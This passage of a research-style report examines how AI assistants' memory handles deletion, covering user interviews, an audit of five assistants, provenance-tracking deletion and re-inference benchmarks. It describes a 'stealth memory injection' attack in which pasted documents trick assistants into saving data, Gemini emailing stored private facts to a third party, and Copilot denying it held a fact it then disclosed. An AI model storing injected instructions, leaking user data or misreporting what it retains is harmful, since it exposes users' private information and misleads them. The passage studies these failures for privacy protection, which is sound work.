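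A profile built from chats needs less attention from the user. Claude's old summary dropped material from deleted chats within a day, and Copilot removes details inferred from deleted chats within a week, so the user doesn't have to find each sentence. However, the user can correct such a profile at its source only by deleting whole conversations, and Copilot provides no text of its inferences to check afterward. Gemini adds an editable page to an automatic profile, which is probably most convenient for most people, provided that later updates keep what the user typed.

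Claude could combine the two approaches by recording which chats led to each entry and offering to delete the related entries when a user deletes a chat. Anthropic doesn't describe such an option, and users who delete a chat to get rid of a fact may well assume that the entry is gone too.

### What users asked for

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, about what they wanted from an assistant's memory. The online interviews followed a set of topics but left room for other questions, and used ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes. They coded the same fifth of the material independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

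Participants wanted to decide what the assistant saved and to edit it themselves. One thought users should write the memories and that the model did not need to refine them. Another wanted a warning before new information replaced an old memory, with the option to refuse. Participants also asked for timed deletion and for separate contexts, so that an assistant could use one set of memories for a task and ignore the rest.

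Current products meet some of these wishes. Claude and Gemini now let users edit memory directly. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months, but the setting applies to chats, not to individual memories. In Claude, each project has its own memory, but chats outside the project can also use it unless the user turns off "Use account memory" for that project.

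The participants were more troubled by inferences about things they had never told the system. One was sure that a model could work out his profession from his questions, and another compared being the subject of such inferences to "running naked". They wanted the assistant to tell them what it had inferred and how confident it was, and to let them delete the result. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft describes any label that separates what a user stated from what the assistant inferred. Without one, "User has diabetes" looks the same in a list of memories whether the user said it or the assistant concluded it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an assistant should treat a significant inference as a guess and ask the user to confirm it. Copilot does something similar at work, where it asks before saving a memory, but it doesn't ask users to confirm what it infers from their chat history.

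The sample was small, young and well educated, so the interviews show what some users want but not how many. Some participants had little experience with the feature. Several believed that an assistant's memory ended with the conversation, and one had turned memory on without opening the page for managing it. Such inexperience is a problem for any design that relies on users to maintain a file, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more control means more effort. Another participant doubted that pressing delete removed anything from the company's database. Outsiders can't inspect the database, but they can delete a fact and test whether the assistant still uses it.

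## An audit of deletion in five commercial assistants

In June and July 2026, researchers at the University of California, Irvine and the University of Alabama tested deletion in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot from Luka (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, *FORGETMENOT*, 2026). They gave free accounts facts about invented people, deleted whatever the settings let them delete, waited 48 hours and asked for the facts again. ChatGPT still answered about a quarter of their direct questions correctly. After ordinary conversations, Claude and Gemini answered almost none. The audit is good evidence that deleted facts can resurface, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because some right answers may have been guesses and some deletions may not have finished.

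### How the audit worked

The researchers invented two user personas, each with 83 attributes in 11 categories such as health, money, family and location. They had a language model fill in rare but plausible details, such as an unusual chronic illness for a young adult. If an assistant later names that illness, it probably got it from the account and not from general knowledge. Social Security and card numbers were random strings in the right format.

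Each persona then talked to each assistant in two ways. In the ordinary condition, the facts came up while the persona got help with everyday tasks such as writing an email or planning expenses, and the persona never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other condition, the persona pasted in a document or email that contained a phrase such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The phrase was part of the document, but an assistant could mistake it for an instruction. Jarin and colleagues call this stealth memory injection.

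The researchers tested three memory settings in turn. They first left everything in place, then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories, and finally deleted the saved memories too. They used a program to operate the assistants' websites, because the versions that companies offer to developers lack the memory feature. The program held about 3,800 conversations. The researchers had hoped to include more assistants, but Meta AI and Perplexity withdrew their memory features during the study, Grok blocked automated use, and Mistral allowed too few messages a day.

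The direct questions asked whether the assistant remembered a particular attribute, such as the user's blood type, and if so to state it exactly. Other, indirect questions put the assistant under pressure to answer or set it a task that required the fact. The leakage rate is the share of answers that disclose the right value:

LR = n / N

Here n is the number of answers containing the value the researchers had planted, and N is the total number of answers. The language model GPT-4.1 judged each answer, and its judgments matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500. Each rate for direct questions is based on roughly 500 answers, from 83 attributes, two personas and three rounds of questions.

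A separate measure, storage, counts an attribute as stored if it appeared at least once on the memory page or in reply to a direct question. ChatGPT stored 81% of the attributes after ordinary conversations, and Claude stored 31%. Pasted text containing a reminder raised Copilot's share from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them when they were in pasted text with a reminder.

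### What the memory pages left out

Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but not the saved memories, then compared each assistant's memory page with its answers to find out how much a user can see. In the ordinary condition, the pages showed about 21% of the 83 attributes and questions about single attributes revealed about 42%, so a user who relied on the page would have seen only half of what the questions revealed. The abstract describes visible memory as revealing "around 20%" less, which makes the gap sound smaller than it was, since the average difference was 21 percentage points.

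The gap varied widely between assistants. ChatGPT's page showed 40% of the attributes, while direct questions revealed 71%. The figures for Replika were 39% and 48%, and Claude had no gap. Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing after ordinary conversations, so everything they disclosed when asked counted towards the gap. The average gap for the other three was about 14 points. Google has since added a page for Gemini, but officially only for subscribers in the United States, not for free users like those in the audit.

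Asking the assistant a general question was no substitute for checking what it had stored. "What do you remember about me?" revealed 31% of the attributes from ChatGPT, fewer than its memory page showed, and only 6% from Claude. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, had already noticed that ChatGPT's reply to a broad question about personal life didn't fully match its list of saved memories, and suggested that it was also searching old chats. In the audit, the old chats were gone from the account, so ChatGPT must have had another source, unless it was guessing or could still use chats that had not yet been fully deleted.

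Even the answer to a specific question can be falsely reassuring. When asked directly, Copilot said it did not have a persona's date of birth, then gave the date when asked indirectly. ChatGPT's answers also varied between rounds. It gave the right value at least once for 71% of the attributes, but only 35% of its answers contained the right value. A single reply that the assistant doesn't know something is therefore weak evidence that the information was deleted.

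The researchers also tried to get an assistant to send stored facts to someone else. They tested only Gemini, with all its memory in place, because the others would not send emails by themselves. In 31.9% of attempts, the email contained the targeted attribute, which nobody had mentioned in that conversation. Overall, 59 of the 83 attributes reached the recipient at least once. Gemini mostly kept identifiers private, but not health conditions or family conflicts. If an assistant has a false belief about its user, an email like this can spread it beyond the reach of the user's controls.

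### Leakage after deletion

The table gives the leakage rate on direct questions before and after the last deletion step. "Before" means the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memories. The approximate figures for Replika are calculated from the published averages for all five assistants.

| Assistant | Ordinary conversations, before | Ordinary conversations, after | Pasted reminders, before | Pasted reminders, after |
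|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Deletion changed most of these figures, but the change for ChatGPT was modest. After ordinary conversations, it still gave about three-quarters as many right answers as before deletion. It disclosed facts such as a persona's ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and an estrangement from parents. Replika's leaks were mostly in the most private categories. It answered correctly about mental health in around 69% of cases after ordinary conversations and in every case after pasted reminders.

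The assistants usually leaked less when asked indirect questions. After ordinary conversations and full deletion, the leak rate on these questions was 13.7% for Copilot, 12.1% for Replika, 6.4% for ChatGPT, 2.9% for Gemini and 0.3% for Claude. With pasted reminders, it reached 18.2% for Replika and 9.9% for ChatGPT. The worst performer therefore depends on which questions are counted. ChatGPT leaked most when asked directly, but Replika leaked most on average across all question types in the pasted-text condition.

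Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five assistants leak after deletion. The evidence is weak for Claude and Gemini in ordinary use. Claude's 0.6% is about three answers out of 500, and the judge is wrong about roughly one answer in a hundred. The rates of 5.0% and 7.9% after pasted reminders are harder to attribute to judging errors.

Deleting only the chats had little effect. Averaged over the five assistants, the rate on direct questions fell from 27.5% before deletion to 23.8% after, while the rate on questions that set a task rose from 20.0% to 24.5%. Deleting chats is unlikely to have made the assistants remember more, so the rise is probably chance. This suggests that differences of four or five points between settings don't mean much, and ChatGPT's fall from 35.0% to 26.7% is not much larger.

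### Copilot's two results

Deleting Copilot's saved memories after ordinary conversations had almost no effect on leakage, but deleting them after pasted reminders nearly eliminated it. Jarin and colleagues report this difference but do not explain it.

This could be largely because of where Copilot kept the facts. After ordinary conversations, its memory page was empty, but Copilot still revealed 35% of the attributes when asked directly. The button for deleting all memories therefore had nothing to delete, and whatever Copilot was using remained. After pasted reminders, the page showed 40% of the attributes, and the button removed them. Microsoft divides Copilot's memory for work accounts similarly.

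This explains only part of the result. Direct questions in the pasted-text condition revealed 58% of the attributes, 18 percentage points more than the page showed. If the attributes missing from the page had survived deletion as often as such attributes did after ordinary conversations, Copilot should still have answered about 10% of the questions correctly, but it answered only 1.9% correctly.

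Timing may account for the rest. For work accounts, Microsoft allows up to seven days to remove details inferred from deleted chats. If the personal version has a comparable schedule, a test after 48 hours could come before the clean-up for one account and after it for another. Microsoft may also have been changing the product at the time. The researchers deleted memories under "manage memories" in the personalisation settings, which is closer to the menus Microsoft describes for the app it released on August 18 than to its instructions for the older one. Or deletion may have failed on one of the accounts. Results for each account and the dates of each test would help to decide between these explanations, but the published figures combine both personas.

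### Memory or guesswork

The Copilot figures do help distinguish memory from guessing. A right answer shows that an assistant kept a fact only if it could not have guessed it. The obvious way to measure guessing is to put the same questions to a new account with no information about the persona, but Jarin and colleagues report no such comparison. However, in the condition where deletion seems to have worked, Copilot gave the right value only 1.9% of the time. The questions and the two personas were the same in the other condition, so guessing should have helped about equally there. Unless Microsoft changed the model between the tests, nearly all of the 23.8% in that condition must have come from stored information.

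Neither of ChatGPT's rates after deletion is low enough to serve as a comparison. They are 26.7% and 28.3%, almost the same, although they differed by ten points before deletion. This could happen if both accounts kept the same hidden profile, or if lucky guesses were equally common in both.

The researchers guarded against guessing by using rare values, and checked their rarity by measuring how improbable GPT-2, a language model from 2019, rated the wording. This works well for a random card number or a rare disease, but it can't make an attribute hard to guess when there are only a handful of possible values, as with gender, marital status, drinking frequency or the number of adults in a household. After pasted reminders, ChatGPT mainly disclosed facts of this kind, namely sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household information.

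Location has the same weakness. The audit tested home address, state, country and ZIP code. Its inclusion of Social Security numbers and US visas suggests that the personas lived in the United States. An assistant might assume that of an English-speaking user or work it out from the internet connection. Location had one of the highest leakage rates after deletion, at 17.5% in the ordinary condition. Identifiers, which are almost impossible to guess, leaked much less, but the assistants had also stored fewer of them to begin with.

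But a model with no record of the user would be very unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis. The wording of the direct questions also made it easy to answer no, and Claude and Gemini almost always did. The published refusal rates allow a rough check on ChatGPT. After ordinary conversations and full deletion, it withheld the value in 86.8% of its replies to indirect questions and gave the right one in 6.4%. The remaining 7% or so presumably include wrong values, for which the researchers had a label but published no totals. If all of them were wrong values, ChatGPT was right about half the times it named a value, a rate that guessing could reach for yes-or-no facts but not for rare diseases.

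So some of ChatGPT's leakage was real, and an unknown part of the 26.7% was not. Asking ChatGPT the same 83 questions from a fresh account would show how large that part is.

Each test conversation was itself a new chat, so if ChatGPT disclosed or guessed a value in the first of the three rounds, it could find its own answer again in the next two. The researchers don't mention clearing the accounts between rounds. Reusing earlier answers could inflate the rate, though it could not explain a correct rare value in the first place.

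### Whether 48 hours was long enough

Jarin and colleagues waited two days because providers warn that deletions take time to spread through their systems. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete a chat permanently. An audit after 48 hours can therefore show that a fact may still turn up after the chats and saved memories have gone from the account, but not that ChatGPT keeps facts beyond OpenAI's deadline.

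Gemini's results suggest that waiting does matter. Google's instructions described an option to delete all memories, but the researchers couldn't find it in their accounts, so for the last step they could only repeat the procedure for deleting chats. Gemini's rate still fell from 10.3% to zero in the ordinary condition and from 21.4% to 7.9% in the other. Since the researchers had no new kind of record to remove, the most likely reason is that Gemini took some time to drop what it had drawn from the chats.

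Claude's results are consistent with that. At the time, Claude still had its old daily summary, which Anthropic said would drop the content of a deleted chat within 24 hours. The page still showed a quarter of the attributes after the researchers deleted the chats, so they may have checked it before the summary reflected the deletions. The summary did reflect them by the final test.

The researchers also may not have deleted everything they could from ChatGPT. They used "delete all chats" and then "delete all" under saved memories, but they don't mention using the separate controls for the synthesized profile, which are "Reference chat history" in the older design and "Delete and turn off memory" in the new one. If the profile survived, the 26.7% measures what a user misses by clearing only the two most obvious places, not a breach of anything OpenAI promised.

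The result would still matter, because someone who has emptied both their chat history and their list of memories could reasonably believe that nothing is left. The remedy would be a clearer button if the profile was the source, or a faster and more complete deletion process if it was not. Testing again after 8 days and after 31, with the profile deleted as well, would distinguish these two explanations.

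A low score can also mean that an assistant has stopped repeating a fact it still stores, as *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) points out. Google has a control with this effect. It told Hindustan Times, for *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, that users can stop specific information from resurfacing while keeping personalisation on. If a user blocked a fact this way, a test like this one could show no leakage while Google still had the record. The 0% for Gemini therefore shows that the facts had stopped coming up, which is what most users notice, but not that Google had erased them.

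### What two invented users can establish

One account is enough to prove that a deletion can fail. If ChatGPT names a user's rare illness two days after the user cleared the chats and saved memories, the information was kept somewhere. But the audit can't support a general rate, such as "ChatGPT retains 27% of what users delete". The answers from its three rounds of 83 questions all come from two personas, and answers from the same account tend to be right or wrong together. If the deletion had failed for one persona and worked for the other, the combined rate would look like a moderate problem affecting everyone.

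The audit also can't establish how the assistants rank today, because most of them have changed. OpenAI planned to bring its new memory system to free users in the weeks after June 4, while the audit was running, so the accounts could have switched systems partway through. Copilot got its new app in August. Topic files replaced Claude's daily summary the same month, and this change is the most likely to matter, because deleting a chat no longer removes what Claude noted from it. Claude's good result therefore can't be assumed to hold for users who delete their chats but not the topic files.

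The task was also simpler than the one most users face. The researchers deleted everything at once, while someone who wants to remove one mistaken entry usually wants to keep the rest, and the remaining chats may contain the same mistake. The planted facts, including some about relatives such as the mother's maiden name, were all true, and the researchers only deleted them. The audit therefore doesn't test whether "User has diabetes" stays corrected to "User's father has diabetes". But deleting everything makes the leaks more troubling, because the assistants had no chats or saved memories left, at least none that the user could see, that they could use to work the facts out again.

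Jarin and colleagues report no replies from the five companies. The closest to a reply are general statements that Hindustan Times published in May 2026, before the audit. Microsoft said users could update or delete specific memories, or all of them, and turn personalisation off. OpenAI pointed to an update that improved how memory finds and retrieves details. Anthropic declined to comment. None of these statements addresses how soon a deleted fact stops affecting answers, and only the companies can say which store the leaked facts came from.

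## Deleting a fact when later messages were built on it

Deleting only the message that contained a fact may not make an assistant forget it, because the model had that message in its input when it wrote later replies, and those replies may repeat or reveal the fact. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) proposes also deleting every reply the model wrote with that message in its input, directly or through other replies. Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that tracks these replies.

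### Three demonstrations

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried to make three commercial assistants forget a fact. She asked ChatGPT to forget something she had just shared, and it reappeared in the next exchange. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, she removed a fact from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but referred to it again later in the chat. Both facts came back because the original messages were still in the chat history and the model could receive them again with the next question. ChatGPT users cannot delete a single message without deleting the whole conversation.

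A Gemini user wrote "I live in Paris", asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and then deleted the four messages about living in Paris and the river. The remaining replies still advised against swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre. When the user then asked for a job application paragraph that had to name a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. The user was outside France at the time, so Gemini probably didn't get the city from the user's location.

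Each demonstration is one conversation, so it establishes that the problem can occur but not how often. The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

### Which replies depend on a message

The context of a reply, context(m), is the set of messages the model received when it generated that reply, including the question it was answering. A message taints a reply if it was in the reply's context, or in the context of another reply that was, and so on through any number of steps. The dependence set Dep(m) contains m and everything it taints:

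Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ with m in context(m′)

Deleting m from the history H means removing all of Dep(m) and nothing else. The user's own messages have no context, so the rule never counts them as tainted. It removes a user message only if that message matches the deletion request.

The table shows an invented conversation with the same pattern of dependencies as one of Ohrimenko's. The last three columns list the messages in each reply's context under three designs.

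| Message | Text | All earlier messages | Last five messages | Selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, user | I live in Paris. | | | |
| 2, reply | Noted, you live in Paris. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, user | Is there a river near me? | | | |
| 4, reply | Yes, the Seine. | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1, 3 |
| 5, user | How long should I boil an egg? | | | |
| 6, reply | About nine minutes. | 1–5 | 1–5 | 5 |
| 7, user | Which museum should I visit here? | | | |
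| 8, reply | The Louvre. | 1–7 | 3–7 | 1, 7 |

If the assistant generates every reply from all earlier messages, message 1 is in the context of all four replies, so Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}. Deleting it leaves three questions without answers, including the one about the egg. If the assistant uses only selected messages for each reply, message 1 is in the context of replies 2, 4 and 8, and none of these is in the context of any other reply. Dep(1) is then {1, 2, 4, 8}, and the answer about the egg is kept.

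Ohrimenko's worked examples give both results for the same conversation, depending on which messages the model receives. Her third example assumes that the model receives the full history, so message 1 reaches all four replies. Her fifth lists only messages 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is correct for the selected contexts she describes in the sixth.

### Why a sliding window does not forget

An assistant that sees only the last few messages can still use a fact from a message it no longer sees. With a window of five messages, message 1 is out of range by the time the model writes reply 8. But reply 4, which names the Seine, is still in range, and that is enough to lead the model to a museum in Paris. A fact can persist this way for as long as each new reply carries some trace of it.

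The window doesn't reduce the number of messages that must be deleted here either. Message 1 was in the window for reply 6, and replies 4 and 6 were in the window for reply 8, so Dep(1) is again {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}. Ohrimenko leaves reply 6 out of the set for her version of this case, but her definition would include it. Even if the window held only the previous exchange and the new question, each reply would depend on the one before it, so deleting a message would remove every later reply.

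### How DeLLM keeps track

DeLLM sits between the user and the model and decides what the model sees.

1. When the user sends a message, DeLLM searches a database of past messages for the ones closest in meaning. It selects up to five and ignores any with a similarity score of 0.25 or less, where 1 is a perfect match.
2. It sends these and the new message to the model, which has no other memory of the user.
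3. It saves the message and the reply. In a separate provenance graph, it draws an arrow to the reply from every message in the reply's context.
4. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows forward from them, and removes everything it reaches.

In ChatGPT, asking the assistant to forget a claim puts the claim back into the history. DeLLM avoids this by not saving the deletion request.

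The selection step matters as much as the graph. If the model were given the whole history each time, the graph would still be accurate, but almost every deletion would remove all the later replies.

Ohrimenko's definition also allows a system to mark messages as unavailable instead of erasing them. That is closer to suppression than deletion, though DeLLM would enforce it by keeping the text out of the model's input.

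### What the experiments measured

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. She compared it with the same models given the whole conversation, and with the same models given no memory, to measure how often they could guess the answer. One dataset described 100 invented people in ten statements each, with one fact per person to forget and three to keep. The other, adapted from the TOFU benchmark, had 40 facts about two fictitious authors to forget and 400 about 20 others to keep. The table gives the share of questions about the facts to forget that the model answered correctly before and after the deletion requests. Another language model judged the answers.

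| Model and data | No memory | Whole conversation | DeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, invented people | 1% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 2.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, invented people | 1.7% | 100% → 98.5% | 100% → 2.5% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, authors | 32.5% | 75% → 70% | 95% → 27.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, authors | 35% | 89% → 95% | 92.5% → 37.5% |

Asking a model to forget something that stayed in its input hardly worked. In one case accuracy rose, possibly because the deletion requests repeated the facts shortly before the questions. With DeLLM, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Ohrimenko writes that it was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of the model without memory, but in her results for gpt-5-nano on the questions about authors, the gap is 2.5 points, or one answer out of 40. When she checked, she found nothing left in the database that contained the answers.

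Showing the model fewer messages had mixed effects on its usefulness. On 100 conversations from an existing memory test, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with gpt-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model saw the whole conversation. With gpt-5-nano, it answered 69% correctly, compared with 76%. On the longer author data, DeLLM did better than showing the whole conversation, by 21 points with gpt-4.1-nano and 2 points with gpt-5-nano.

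After deletion, accuracy on the facts to keep stayed at about 100% for the invented people and rose by six to nine points for the authors. This is only partly reassuring, because the user had stated all of these facts in separate messages, and the rule never taints a user's message. This test could not detect the rule's main drawback, the loss of useful replies.

A simpler method is to delete every message that resembles the fact. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. The method had to delete so many messages to forget as thoroughly as DeLLM that accuracy on the facts to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%. A more cautious setting kept that accuracy at 86% but still let the model answer 9% of the questions about forgotten facts. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the graph, because this method gave the model the whole remaining history, while DeLLM gave it a selection.

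DeLLM needs little extra storage because the graph holds only a few message numbers for each reply. Ohrimenko does not report response times or running costs.

### What strictness costs

The rule also deletes harmless replies. A user who wants an assistant to forget where they live could lose its answer about how long to boil an egg. Ohrimenko defends the rule because any reply written while the assistant could see the fact may contain a trace of it, and a trace can do more damage once an assistant can send emails or use other tools. But she accepts that some applications could relax the rule by following the arrows for only a few steps, or by estimating which messages influenced a reply. They could also show the user everything due for deletion and ask for confirmation, which seems the best option when the list is short.

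*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) supports the strict rule with a proof, which assumes that a model's output depends only on its input, its weights and chance. Under that assumption, a record can't contain information from the deleted message if neither the message nor any of its descendants was in the input when the model wrote the record. The proof fails if the user gave the same information elsewhere, and it doesn't cover information already in the model's weights.

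The researchers also tested a looser rule that counts only the three items closest in meaning to a new record as its sources. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had the model Qwen2.5-7B write summaries and facts from them. When they erased only the original messages, an attacker with full access to the storage could still recover 67 of the secrets. Under the looser rule, the attacker could not recover any exact secret but could still read the topic of 13, while under the strict rule the attacker could recover neither.

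Ameur and colleagues also measured how many records are lost when a user deletes messages. If the user deletes a random share p of all messages, a record that depends on f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. With p at 1%, a record based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 180 has a 16% chance. In their tests, deleting 1% of messages removed 73% of the records when the model summarised whole sessions and reread its earlier summaries. When the model worked from four messages at a time, the same deletion removed only 3.8% of the records, and its answers were slightly better.

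Existing memory software tends to use the wider view. Mem0, an open-source tool that developers can add to an assistant, shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts new memories. When Ameur and colleagues applied the strict rule to a run of 60 messages, only 3 of 130 memories remained.

A system can make up for such losses by rewriting the deleted records from what remains, which restored answers to their earlier quality in the same study. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a whole session. Its method returns to the step where the fact entered and reruns the session from there without it. If the fact entered at step τ of T, the system has to repeat T − τ + 1 steps, so a recent disclosure takes less computation to undo than an early one. In the paper's tests, the method matched the result of a full restart while recomputing about a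 ninth as much text.

Yao and colleagues also found that a deleted fact can still affect an agent's choices in ways that asking the agent about the fact would not reveal. They gave an agent a preference against one of two similar companies and then withdrew it. When they deleted only the memory record, the agent still avoided that company every time and never mentioned why. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the company 32% of the time, as did the agent they had rerun. Rerunning has a weakness in ordinary chats, though, because it keeps the user's later messages unchanged. For example, a user who wrote "thanks, what time does the Louvre open?" was responding to a reply that may no longer exist.

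### Profile entries that outlive their chat

The same reasoning applies to saved memories and profiles. Ohrimenko suggests treating a summary as a derived message, with arrows from every message it was based on. If the user deletes one of those messages, the system rewrites the summary from the others. Ameur and colleagues describe a user called Alice who tells her assistant a new door code. The assistant writes a summary that evening and, a week later, a profile entry based on the summary. The profile entry belongs to the dependence set of Alice's message, even though the message was only an indirect source.

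Few systems trace what was built on a deleted fact. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that forgetting usually changes one copy of a record while summaries made from it survive. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted a message containing a secret code but left the summary. The model then gave the code in about two-thirds of cases, and never in matched cases where it had not seen the code. The high rate is unsurprising because their summaries copied the messages. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used summaries written by a model, which often left the codes out, and still recovered about 20% of them. Both teams reduced the rate to zero by also removing or rewriting the summaries.

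*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful precaution. It first withdraws every affected record, so that the assistant can't use it in the meantime, and then rebuilds those it still has grounds for. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected records in use. Rebuilding worked better after corrections, which supply a replacement fact to build on, than after deletions. On one set of tasks, the system restored 45.1% of the records it could try to repair after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. On another set, it restored 33.1% and 5.1%. The tasks mostly involved software tools and long assignments, but the same advantage should apply when a user changes "User has diabetes" to "User's father has diabetes".

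All these methods need a complete log kept from the start. Ohrimenko could not use her graph on the existing conversations in her memory test because nobody had recorded which messages led to which replies. A provider that adds such a log now would have the same problem with old profile entries.

A profile built from hundreds of chats depends on all of them, and so does every reply that used the profile. Under the strict rule, deleting one message could therefore remove most of what the assistant wrote afterwards. *LMLineage* (2026) demonstrates a finer log that traces each sentence of a memory entry to its likely sources, so that a user could remove one sentence and keep the others. But the method estimates how much each source contributed, so it can miss an influence, as the looser rule did in the tests with planted secrets.

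Provenance links also run in only one direction, from a message to what the system derived from it. If the user deletes the question about how long an insulin pen keeps, the system can follow the links to the saved memory "User has diabetes" and then to the profile sentence about managing the condition. If the user instead deletes the saved memory, the system removes anything derived from it but not the question it came from, so it can make the same mistake again.

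## Working out a deleted fact from what remains

Re-inference happens when an assistant relearns a deleted fact from messages that never stated it, as it could from the questions about insulin and low-sugar recipes. This can happen even when the deletion worked. To measure the risk, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, planted 456 secrets in long invented conversations and deleted the messages that stated them. A language model given the right remaining records could still work out at least 85% of the secrets.

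### Which messages have to go

Zhang and colleagues call a message that states the secret a disclosure. Evidence is any message that supports the secret without stating it. A sufficient set is a combination of evidence from which the secret follows, with nothing in it to spare. To make an assistant forget the secret, a deletion has to include every disclosure and at least one message from each sufficient set. If D is the set of disclosures, 𝒮 the collection of sufficient sets and X the set of deleted messages, the condition is:

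D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

A group of evidence messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set is called a cut.

In the diabetes example, let E1 be the request for recipes, E2 the question about insulin and E3 the pharmacy's reminder, and suppose the reminder doesn't name the patient. No single message convinces the assistant that the user has diabetes, but E1 and E2 together do, and so do E2 and E3. The sufficient sets are {E1, E2} and {E2, E3}. Since E2 is in both, deleting the insulin question is enough. If the recipes and the reminder would also convince the assistant, {E1, E3} is a third sufficient set. Deleting any one message now leaves the other two, so the user has to delete two. (The secrets in the benchmark are true and really do follow from the evidence. Here the sets are only sufficient to mislead the assistant.)

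Database researchers have worked on the same problem. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) describes "cuesets", groups of table cells that together reveal a sensitive one. Its method hides at least one cell from each group, starting with the cell that appears in the most groups. This is practical in a database because the designers can write down the rules that connect cells, such as that an employee's level determines their pay. Nobody writes such rules for a chat history, so an assistant would first have to work out which groups of facts reveal the deleted one.

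### How the test works

The benchmark has 15 conversations, each covering one to three months of a person's work, family and social life. Each conversation averages 2,893 turns, or single messages, and contains about thirty secrets. A typical secret has eight evidence turns, each in a different session, which form about sixteen sufficient sets. On average, deleting three well-chosen turns breaks every set for a secret, and no secret needs more than five deletions. The researchers designed every secret and its evidence by hand, then had GPT-6 write the dialogue. They also added about 27 look-alikes per secret, which resemble the evidence but don't support the conclusion.

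They tested five memory designs with four language models. The designs cover common ways of building an assistant, though none is a commercial product. Two keep the original text and search it, either by turn or by session. The other three write summaries, either alongside the text or in place of it.

After each deletion, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the secret. The question has four options, and the model may decline to answer. To be counted as correct, the model has to pick the right option with the options in two different orders. In checks, one of the models recovered 96–99% of the secrets from all the evidence, but none from the most useful single evidence turn or from the question alone. A correct answer therefore almost certainly means that the model combined several records.

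Zhang and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets the model gets right when the assistant searches its own memory as usual. Residual recovery is the share the same model gets right when the researchers skip the search and hand it every surviving record that came from the evidence or the disclosure. The first measures what the assistant is likely to reveal, and the second what its memory still supports. The gap between them, as a proportion of residual recovery, is the hidden-risk share:

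hidden-risk share = (residual − native) / residual

For example, the design that searches by turn, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ended with a native recovery of 10.3% and a residual recovery of 44.3%. Its hidden-risk share is (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, which means about 77% of the secrets the model could still work out did not come up in the assistant's own searches.

### What survived deletion

The researchers first deleted the disclosure and every stored record made from it. They then let the assistant delete ten more turns. To choose them, the assistant searched its memory using the user's deletion request, and the language model picked ten of the twenty turns it found. The table gives the range across the four models.

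| Memory design | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, searched by turn | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Original text, searched by session | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (text and daily summaries) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (rewritten narratives) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
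| LightMem (merged summaries) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

Deleting the disclosure made the assistants answer fewer questions correctly but only slightly reduced what they could have worked out from the remaining information. The ten extra deletions helped more but still left 39–76% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting the right five items would have been enough to protect any secret in the benchmark.

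An assistant can thus seem to have forgotten much more than it has. With the design that searches by turn, the hidden-risk share rose from 5–9% before any deletion to 76–82% at the end, and it rose for every other combination of memory design and model too. The clean-up removes the records that a search finds easily, which are also the ones most likely to influence an ordinary answer. The remaining records are harder to find, but a differently worded question could still bring them up, as could a background process like ChatGPT's, which doesn't depend on one search.

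### Why the search is the bottleneck

The assistant could fail because ten deletions are too few, the model chooses badly from the candidates, or the candidates don't include enough of the evidence. To find out which matters most, Zhang and colleagues varied the numbers of candidates and deletions for 144 of the secrets, using three of the memory designs and two models.

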